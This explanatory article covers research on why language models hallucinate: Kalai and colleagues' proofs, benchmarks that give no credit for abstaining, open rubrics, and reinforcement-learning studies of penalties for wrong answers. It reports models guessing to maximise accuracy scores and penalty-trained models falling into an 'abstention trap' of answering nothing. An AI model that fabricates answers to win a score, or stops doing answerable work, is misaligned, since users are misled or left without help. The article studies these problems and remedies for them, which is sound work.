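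If a user asks about Mayor Dorn without pasting in the article, the answer "63" belongs to E, the set of errors, while "58" and "I don't know" belong to V, the set of valid responses. A lucky guess of "58" is therefore valid, although someone who judges an answer by whether the model had the knowledge to give it would call it a hallucination. "Costs 4 million" is an error because it is false. But if the model copied the price from the newspaper, the theorem can't explain the error, because it assumes error-free training data, which would not include that article. The preprint discusses copied falsehoods separately, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

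The abstract definition treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination in long answers.

### Producing statements and judging them

In the first half of the argument, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model that does badly at telling valid statements from errors will also do badly at producing valid statements.

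Imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training data, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can be turned into a judge of this pile by a simple rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of the pile that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model produces an error when it writes a statement itself. Then

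err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

The term |V| / |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The other correction, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements that the judge would accept and how often those statements occur in the training data.

The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes a judge can make.

1. The judge may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. If the judge accepts it, the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
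2. The judge may reject a valid statement. Rejected valid statements make up twice as large a share of the training data as of the pile, because only half the pile comes from the data. If δ is small, statements with low probability make up about the same share of the model's own output. At most |V| / |E| of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid statements and each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

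The bound is very tight for a model that has no information about Dorn's age and gives each of forty ages a probability of 1/40. There are 39 wrong ages, so the judge accepts only ages with a probability above 1/39 and rejects all forty. This includes the correct age, 58, which makes up half the pile, so err_iiv is 1/2. No age exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/39, or 97.4 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 39/40, or 97.5 percent.

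Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the statements that the judge accepts make up 60 percent of the training data but only 50 percent of the model's output. Raising the model's probabilities for all of these statements by the same factor would improve its fit to the data, so training tends to make that change. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute value of the slope of the training loss with respect to this factor. The slope is zero once no such change would improve the fit.

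A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the bound, because such a model writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training data, so its δ is large. For the same reason, the theorem does not imply that a finished product must hallucinate. The preprint gives the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know". OpenAI lists the belief that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions.

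The paper calls a small δ a weak form of calibration and says that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means agreement with the training data, so the claim does not imply that alignment should make a model's confidence less reliable. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will differ from its training data in how often it abstains, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still match how often they are right.

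### Facts missing from the training data

The bound is useful when something is known about err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues estimate it for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern predicts. In their model, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the other questions. Each of the N training examples pairs a question with either its correct answer or an abstention.

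The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate of any model trained on these data satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, then a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

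The errors that the theorem guarantees concern facts the model never saw. Singletons, the facts it saw once, serve only to estimate how common those unseen facts are, and Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample belong to people who appear in it once, the next birthday from the same source has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to someone not in the sample. A real model may also forget facts that it saw once, which would add to its errors.

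If one article in the training data gives Dorn's age, an ideal learner will answer "58" correctly. It will make its errors on mayors whose ages appear nowhere in the data. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the fact that training can't depend on an answer that isn't in the data. One can therefore imagine drawing the missing answers at random after training, when the model's guesses are already fixed.

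The correction terms can lower the guaranteed error rate more than the example of 20 percent suggests. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, the first correction is only half a percentage point. The second depends on the amount of data and is about 1.5 points with 100 million examples. If δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20 percent then guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 percent. With one million examples, the second correction is nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8 percent.

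"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves that the bound can't be much higher. It describes a learner that memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, the learner abstains as often as the data do and guesses at random the rest of the time. For birthdays, with 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20 percent, its error rate would be at most about 20.1 percent. Its δ is zero, so it meets the theorem's standard of calibration even though its error rate is close to the singleton rate.

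The theorem unrealistically assumes error-free data, a single way of writing each fact, and training examples that resemble the questions users later ask. Kalai and colleagues argue that error rates should be higher when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that facts are random, but many real facts are partly predictable, so a model could guess better than the theorem allows and have a lower error rate. For example, mayors are seldom 20 years old, and a model that knows when Dorn left school can estimate her age.

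According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration. This relationship also fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. When the singleton rate is zero, however, the theorem doesn't imply that a model must make errors, so it can't explain the errors that do occur.

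Invented references are an important example. Authors publicize their work, so a title usually appears in several places, and the singleton rate for titles should be low. Yet chatbots are notorious for citing works that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict a lower bound and suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database would. If so, the singleton rate doesn't account for this kind of hallucination.

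### Errors that more data would not fix

The theorem about judging statements also covers models that can't represent a pattern even when the data contain it. A trigram model, a kind common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both openings end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each. Over the two sentences, it will be wrong at least half the time.

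Current models have weaknesses of this kind too. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The question already contained all the necessary information, so a different method was enough to answer it.

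The preprint also mentions problems that no practical computation can solve, such as breaking a secure code, and questions unlike those in the training data, such as whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead. Writing "the council rejected it" in a summary of an article that reports the council's approval counts as a failure of the model, because the article contained the correct fact.

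### Why a blank never beats a guess

The second half of the argument is about why some errors survive the training that follows pretraining.

If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, accuracy scoring gives it p points on average for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer, provided that one of its possible answers would earn the point.

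If a model guesses the ages of 1,000 mayors, with forty equally likely ages for each, it will get about 25 right and 975 wrong. A model that abstains will make no false statements, but its accuracy will be zero, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy will place the guesser first.

Students also guess in exams, but they learn elsewhere that making things up has consequences. Kalai and colleagues write that models, by contrast, are "always in exam mode". Developers use test scores to choose data, model designs, training methods and other techniques. A technique that halves false answers may look worse if it also loses a few correct ones.

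More capable models would not remove the incentive to guess altogether. A search engine helps only when it finds the answer, and when it doesn't, accuracy scoring still favours a guess. OpenAI notes that some models get nearly every question right on simple tests of facts, but argues that accuracy in real use will stay below 100 percent because some questions are ambiguous and others ask for information that isn't available.

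### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to find out how common accuracy scoring is. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining.

| Benchmarks | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | multiple-choice questions | none |
| BIG-Bench Hard | multiple choice or an exact answer | none |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | mathematics problems | none |
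| IFEval | following instructions about form | none |
| SWE-bench | repairing software | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | none |
| WildBench | replies to real users, scored from 1 to 10 | some |

Even WildBench may score an honest "I don't know" below a partly false answer. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. Many of these benchmarks also use language models to grade replies, and those models sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

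Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that this is not a measure of hallucination, because a model could answer every question wrong, state 0 percent confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

The survey shows what these leaderboards reported in June 2025. It is small, and the authors chose leaderboards for their influence, so the nine-in-ten figure is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. They mention that the project behind one of the four leaderboards has another that includes a test on which "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

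Only some of the ten tests in the survey measure factual memory. Submitting a faulty software repair is a different kind of error from making up a mayor's age. The survey can explain invented ages only if a habit of guessing on mathematics and programming tests carries over to questions about people. This is plausible, since Song, Shi and Zhao found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. But they studied a reward used in training, while the survey covers scores that developers see afterwards.

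### Two small models on the same questions

Results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. OpenAI used it to compare an older model, o4-mini, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5. For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues repeated the test on o4-mini and what they call GPT-5-mini, first in the usual way and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would receive credit. The figures are percentages.

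| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures: o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| OpenAI's figures: gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| New run: o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| New run: GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| New run, told to guess: o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| New run, told to guess: GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse their order, with o4-mini scoring 20.25 out of 100 and the newer model 20.7.

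When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. The change also gives some indication of how well its earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, the added guesses were right roughly 9 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the questions it had answered before being told to guess.

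This comparison supports the claim that a model that fabricates more can score higher on accuracy. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy on this test, so developers don't always follow such scores.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then a model with probability p of being right can expect

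p − (1 − p)L

points for answering. This is positive only when p is above L / (1 + L). The table shows the expected score of a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer.

| Penalty L | Answer only if more confident than | Expected score at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50 percent | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75 percent | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90 percent | −3.0 |

The same model should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 3. For Dorn's age, where a guess has a 1-in-40 chance, abstaining is better at any penalty above 1/39 of a point. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. The *Nature* article has 3.)

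A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t = L / (1 + L), the model should again answer only when its confidence is above t. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If leaving a question blank earns 75 percent of the credit, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75 percent sure.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The preprint lists several entrance exams that use or have used them, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two additions. The first is to state the penalty in the question, which the preprint calls an explicit confidence target and the *Nature* article calls an *open rubric*. The second is to apply such rubrics to the benchmarks developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test has little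 influence when most other scores reward guessing.

Stating the penalty matters because no single value suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could be dangerous. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, much as Schulman had, but assign no numbers. If the penalty is not stated, a cautious model will do best at some values and one that guesses more readily will do best at others. If the penalty is included in the question, one model can do well at every value by adjusting how often it abstains. The preprint calls this ability "behavioral calibration", and a tester can check it without asking the model for a probability.

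### An experiment with four models

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues test whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026.

The technique is a consistency check, in which a model answers the question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. A model that picks Dorn's age at random from forty possibilities will usually give two different ages and therefore abstain.

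Each cell below shows the average score without the check, then with it. In the columns with a penalty, a wrong answer subtracts one point.

| Model | No penalty, no rubric in the question | Penalty, no rubric in the question | No penalty, open rubric | Penalty, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, then 0.61 | 0.43, then 0.52 | 0.71, then 0.73 | 0.46, then 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, then 0.42 | 0.05, then 0.28 | 0.50, then 0.51 | 0.18, then 0.30 |
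| Grok 4 | 0.49, then 0.36 | 0.02, then 0.21 | 0.49, then 0.51 | 0.22, then 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, then 0.34 | 0.07, then 0.14 | 0.46, then 0.47 | 0.14, then 0.17 |

The left-hand column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. But it prevented many more wrong answers than correct ones. The scores imply that it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent of questions, and GPT-5's from 44 to 14 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see only a loss of 10 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 7 for GPT-5.

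With an open rubric, the check improved every score, even when there was no penalty. But the no-penalty result depends on a change in procedure. Because the rubric in that case ruled out abstaining, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. This choice raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.73. The increase shows that a developer could use two answers with or without a penalty and not lose accuracy, but it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

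All four models also scored higher with the check when the scorer subtracted a point for each wrong answer without telling them. A benchmark with a hidden penalty would therefore also have given developers a reason to adopt the check. The open rubric allows a fair test at several penalties, including zero.

Stating the rubric changed the models' behavior even without the check. Grok 4's score with a penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about the same gain as the check produced on its own. When the rubric instead called for a best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

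Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the required confidence rose. The models were still overconfident, however. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

### Objections to the argument

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely add that it will lose three points for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use in this respect. The developer or the company deploying the model could set the threshold in advance, and the preprint suggests putting it in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. But someone still has to choose the number. A model could also follow every stated rubric perfectly and still guess when there is none, since the proposal doesn't specify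 what it should do by default.

The argument's main causal claim is also untested. The experiment shows that accuracy scoring would rank a useful technique below doing nothing, but not that any developer rejected such a technique because of a leaderboard, or that a model fabricated more as a result. The indirect evidence is that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the ten benchmarks, and that Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to become widely used. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

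Developers can also choose to reward abstention in training and report error rates beside accuracy, as OpenAI did for its small GPT-5 model. Doing so may lower their models' leaderboard rankings, but a company that publishes its own accuracy scores shares responsibility for the incentive to guess.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Both versions of the paper acknowledge this, and the *Nature* article cites work from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Proposing penalties again could still make a difference because earlier ones were mostly limited to specialized tests, where a cautious model gained a little but then lost more on the main leaderboards. Changing the main tests would remove that disadvantage, but the people who run them would have to agree, which is why the paper calls the problem "socio-technical."

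Users may also dislike a model that often declines to answer. GPT-5-mini left 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions blank, though most of its guesses would have been wrong. Earlier dialogue researchers treated "I don't know" as a fault in chatbots because it was dull. Neither version of the paper measures what users prefer. Its proposal allows for different preferences, since someone who can easily check an answer could ask for a low confidence threshold and a hospital could require a high one.

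A guess labelled as a guess might suit many users better than a confident answer or no answer. If a user asks how old Dorn is, "probably in her fifties, but I don't know" gives some information and makes the uncertainty clear. The proposed scoring has only three categories (correct, wrong and abstained), so it has no obvious place for such an answer. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" but consider it better than the usual division into right and wrong, which gives no credit for expressing doubt.

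An answer key can also be wrong. If the test writers took the price of Dorn's bridge from the newspaper, "4 million" would earn a point and "5 million" would lose three under that penalty. A penalty makes a model more careful about disagreeing with the key, which helps only where the key is correct.

These objections mostly concern the second half of the argument, that accuracy scoring rewards guessing. The first half is a set of proofs about pretrained models, so any dispute is over whether their assumptions describe real training. The two halves are independent, because accuracy scoring would reward guessing whatever caused a model's ignorance, and the bounds on pretrained models don't depend on how models are evaluated.

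### How the argument treats earlier alignment methods

Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the "effective mitigations", citing the InstructGPT paper, and don't present alignment training as the source of the problem. In the preprint, they add that RLHF and DPO have reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They argue that the scores developers use to compare models work against these methods.

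Earlier results support this only in part. RLHF seemed to help InstructGPT with common misconceptions. But training on example answers alone can account for the drop in unsupported details on tasks with a supplied document, and DPO increased the number of false claims in the biographies that Lin and colleagues tested. The preprint allows for such results in one place, where it says that current post-training may make some hallucinations worse.

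Leaderboards can't explain everything that went wrong in that training. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness, so a guess such as "Dorn, 63" could earn a reward even if no benchmark scored it for accuracy. Changing how SWE-bench or Humanity's Last Exam is scored would not remove this similar incentive, because the developer would also have to change what the labelers reward.

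## Whether penalizing wrong answers reduces fabrication

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to subtract points for wrong answers. Developers can also add the penalty to the training reward, which changes the model directly and doesn't require benchmarks to change their scoring. Several research teams have tried this since 2025, mostly on open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

### Giving abstention its own reward

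In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. For comparison, they trained the same models with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, which penalized "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

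Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each question and compares the rewards. The response with reward rᵢ gets the value

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Suppose the model answers the question about Mayor Dorn's age once with "63" and once with "I don't know". Under the two-way reward both responses get −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the three-way reward they get −1 and 0, which gives the guess a value of −1 and the abstention a value of +1. If a third response is the correct "58", the value of abstaining drops to 0 and training favors the correct answer. Abstention therefore gains only on questions where the model's other attempts mostly fail.

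Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the average percentages of correct and wrong answers across all four sets. The models could read retrieved documents in two of the rows.

| Model | Before training (correct, wrong) | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32.1, 53.1 | 36.7, 63.3 | 31.0, 20.5 |
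| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7, 54.1 | 52.2, 47.7 | 44.4, 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 22.7, 61.4 | 28.6, 70.6 | 18.6, 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6, 46.5 | 47.9, 50.1 | 37.6, 14.6 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than 60 percent in every row. Compared with the untrained models, it lowered the share of correct answers by at most 4 percentage points, and in one row it raised that share by nearly 7. The two-way reward is the fairer baseline, because a developer who trains a model could have chosen it instead. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 10 points.

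The two-way results also support the claim that rewarding accuracy encourages fabrication. When the models answered from memory, that reward raised wrong answers by about 10 points and nearly eliminated abstention. Since the two versions differ only in the reward, this is direct evidence about the effect of training, though not of leaderboards.

The effect carried over to the three datasets that the models had not trained on. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Qwen's wrong answers from memory fell from 76.7 to 5.3 percent, but its correct answers also fell by more than half, from 7.9 to 3.6 percent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, training lowered the model's error rate from 16.3 to 12.7 percent, and the model solved slightly more problems.

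R-Tuning, an older method, did much worse on the same math problems. It fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" when the model lacks the answer, much as Gekhman and colleagues had done. The model had solved 83 percent of the problems before this training. Afterward, it solved 2.4 percent and abstained on 91.3 percent, although it had learned when to abstain on another kind of question.

The model trained with the three-way reward was more selective about when it abstained. When given documents, Llama abstained on 24 percent of all CRAG questions but on 84.5 percent of a subset that almost none of the tested methods could answer.

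### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. "Dorn, 63" with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and with a confidence of 0.025 it earns almost exactly 0.

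If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, where the reward is p². The model therefore does best to pick its most probable answer and report its confidence accurately. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, the model can earn more by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence.

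Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs to read. Before training, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question in two-thirds of cases. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct (percent) | Calibration error | Six other sets: correct (percent) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
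| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

The new reward hardly changed accuracy on HotpotQA, so the model still gave a wrong answer to 38 percent of the questions. That is no improvement if every false statement counts as a hallucination, but Kim and colleagues, who count only confident errors, would see a large improvement. In practice, the benefit depends on a user reading the model's stated confidence or a program using it to withhold doubtful answers.

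The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 34. But Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an error of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and their model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model on open rubrics. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct math problems, each with a randomly chosen confidence threshold t, and told it that a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. This failed in preliminary runs. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The researchers think the changing thresholds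 made the training signal too noisy. Their result suggests that training on open rubrics won't necessarily teach a model to follow them, though it doesn't count against using them as tests.

They then had the model state its confidence, and a program compared that number with the threshold. When they averaged a rescaled version of the penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1, they got the same reward that Damani and colleagues had used.

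Wu and colleagues trained the model only on math, but they also tested it on the factual questions of SimpleQA. It answered very few correctly, 6.2 percent before training and 5.8 percent after. The published results imply that if a program withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50 percent, the untrained model would still give wrong answers to 80 to 86 percent of the questions, and the trained one to 40 to 46 percent. The paper's summary describes the trained model's calibration error as on par with that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results support this for Gemini (0.46 against 0.45) but not for Grok 4 (0.31).

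A model that is nearly always wrong can improve its calibration by lowering all its confidence scores. A better test is how often it gives a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. For Wu and colleagues' model, this figure rose from 56 to 70 percent on SimpleQA and from 72 to 90 percent on hard math problems. For Damani and colleagues' model, it rose from 54 to 68 percent on the six unfamiliar sets, nearly the same as on HotpotQA (69 percent). Some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones therefore carries over to new subjects, although Wu and colleagues' model was much better at this on math, which it was trained on.

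### Models that stop answering

A penalty can also teach a model to stop answering altogether. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially got 70 percent of its answers right on GSM8K's training problems. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining score the same on average if the penalty is 2.34 points. With a penalty a quarter larger, the model still answered 94 percent of the time, because training soon made it accurate enough for answering to score better than abstaining. With a penalty four times as large, it would have needed an accuracy of 90 percent. It reached 77 percent in one run and 80 in the other, and stopped answering within 80 training steps. Some of the problems were probably easy enough for it to be over 90 percent sure, and a model with good judgment would have kept answering those.

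*KARL* (2026) derives an explanation from the GRPO formula. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always earn the higher reward in these groups, so the model may learn to abstain before it has found the correct answers it could give. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning. The paper calls this an "abstention trap".

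A poor grader can have the same effect. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer was correct. When they replaced it with simple rules, the trained model answered 3.6 percent of CRAG questions wrongly and, as their scores imply, essentially none correctly. The rules presumably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so the model was penalized for answering even when it was right.

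The size of the reward for abstaining matters too. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), raising this reward from −0.5 to 0.3 on medical multiple-choice questions took a 2-billion-parameter model from never abstaining to always abstaining. A 4-billion-parameter model did better, abstaining on 41 percent of the questions while its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent. On open-ended questions, the same training failed because the models wrote "I don't know" so rarely that the reward had little to reinforce.

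Even when a model abstains sensibly, making it more cautious eventually removes more correct answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which raises the confidence needed for an answer from 50 to 75 percent. Llama's wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points and its correct answers by 6.1, compared with the neutral reward. About 63 percent of the answers it withheld would therefore have been correct, which is consistent with a model that has begun to withhold answers it is 50 to 75 percent sure of. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

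One countermeasure is to penalize needless abstention. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that was not penalized for abstaining on answerable questions became the best at refusing unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. Penalizing wrongful abstention restored much of that accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, adjusts the reward for refusing based on the model's estimated ability on each question and how often it has been refusing. Both methods need extra information about either which questions have answers or what the model can do. Gekhman and colleagues needed millions of trial answers to find out what a model could do.

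*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty also trains a model for only one balance between answers and errors. A developer who wanted a cautious model for hospitals and one that guesses more readily for quiz games would have to train two models. The paper proposes a method and says it lets one model follow different targets. Wu and colleagues had tried to do this with stated penalties and failed.

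### A benchmark that subtracts points

The best-known test with a penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory, with an instruction to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The main score is

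100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that leaves everything blank gets 0. When the test appeared in November 2025, a blank sheet would have ranked fourth among 36 models.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

i / (p + i + a).

The rate's denominator leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. GPT-5.5 had a reported rate of 86 percent in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy as 57 percent, the highest of any model. It therefore answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly, which is 86 percent of the 43 percent it didn't answer correctly. The website Live in the Future wrote that the model is wrong "nearly nine times out of ten" when it goes beyond its training data. That correctly treats the rate as conditional,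 but the test doesn't show what was in the training data, and a model can also be wrong about a fact it has seen.

The table compares models tested on the first version of the test with two tested on version 1.1, which appeared in October 2026. All figures except the net score are percentages, and those marked ≈ are calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
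|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | ≈ 49 | ≈ −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | ≈ 49 | ≈ 31 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 86 | ≈ 37 | ≈ 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1.1) | 68 | ≈ 69 | ≈ 22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | ≈ 59 | 11 | ≈ 5 | 54 |

GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. If it had also correctly answered every question it left blank or got partly right, its rate would have risen to 100 percent without a single additional error. A model that answers few questions correctly can also have a low rate. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1 percent. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4 percent. Argon was not among the top three by net score, so it answered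 at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

The best net score rose from 4.8 at launch to 13 a little later, and then to 54 in a year. When the best score was 13, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models were above zero. The real improvement is probably larger, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it. Gemini 4 Carbon's result shows that a model can answer many questions correctly and still make few errors. The scores can't show how Google achieved this, or whether it trained with a penalty of any kind.

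The size of the penalty still affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon and would rank higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

### What developers and leaderboards report

Some developers have begun to publish scores of this kind. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the company tested the model, includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They call this arguably better than plain accuracy. OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 ranks correct, missing and wrong answers but assigns them no numbers, so a model could comply and still guess when its confidence is quite low.

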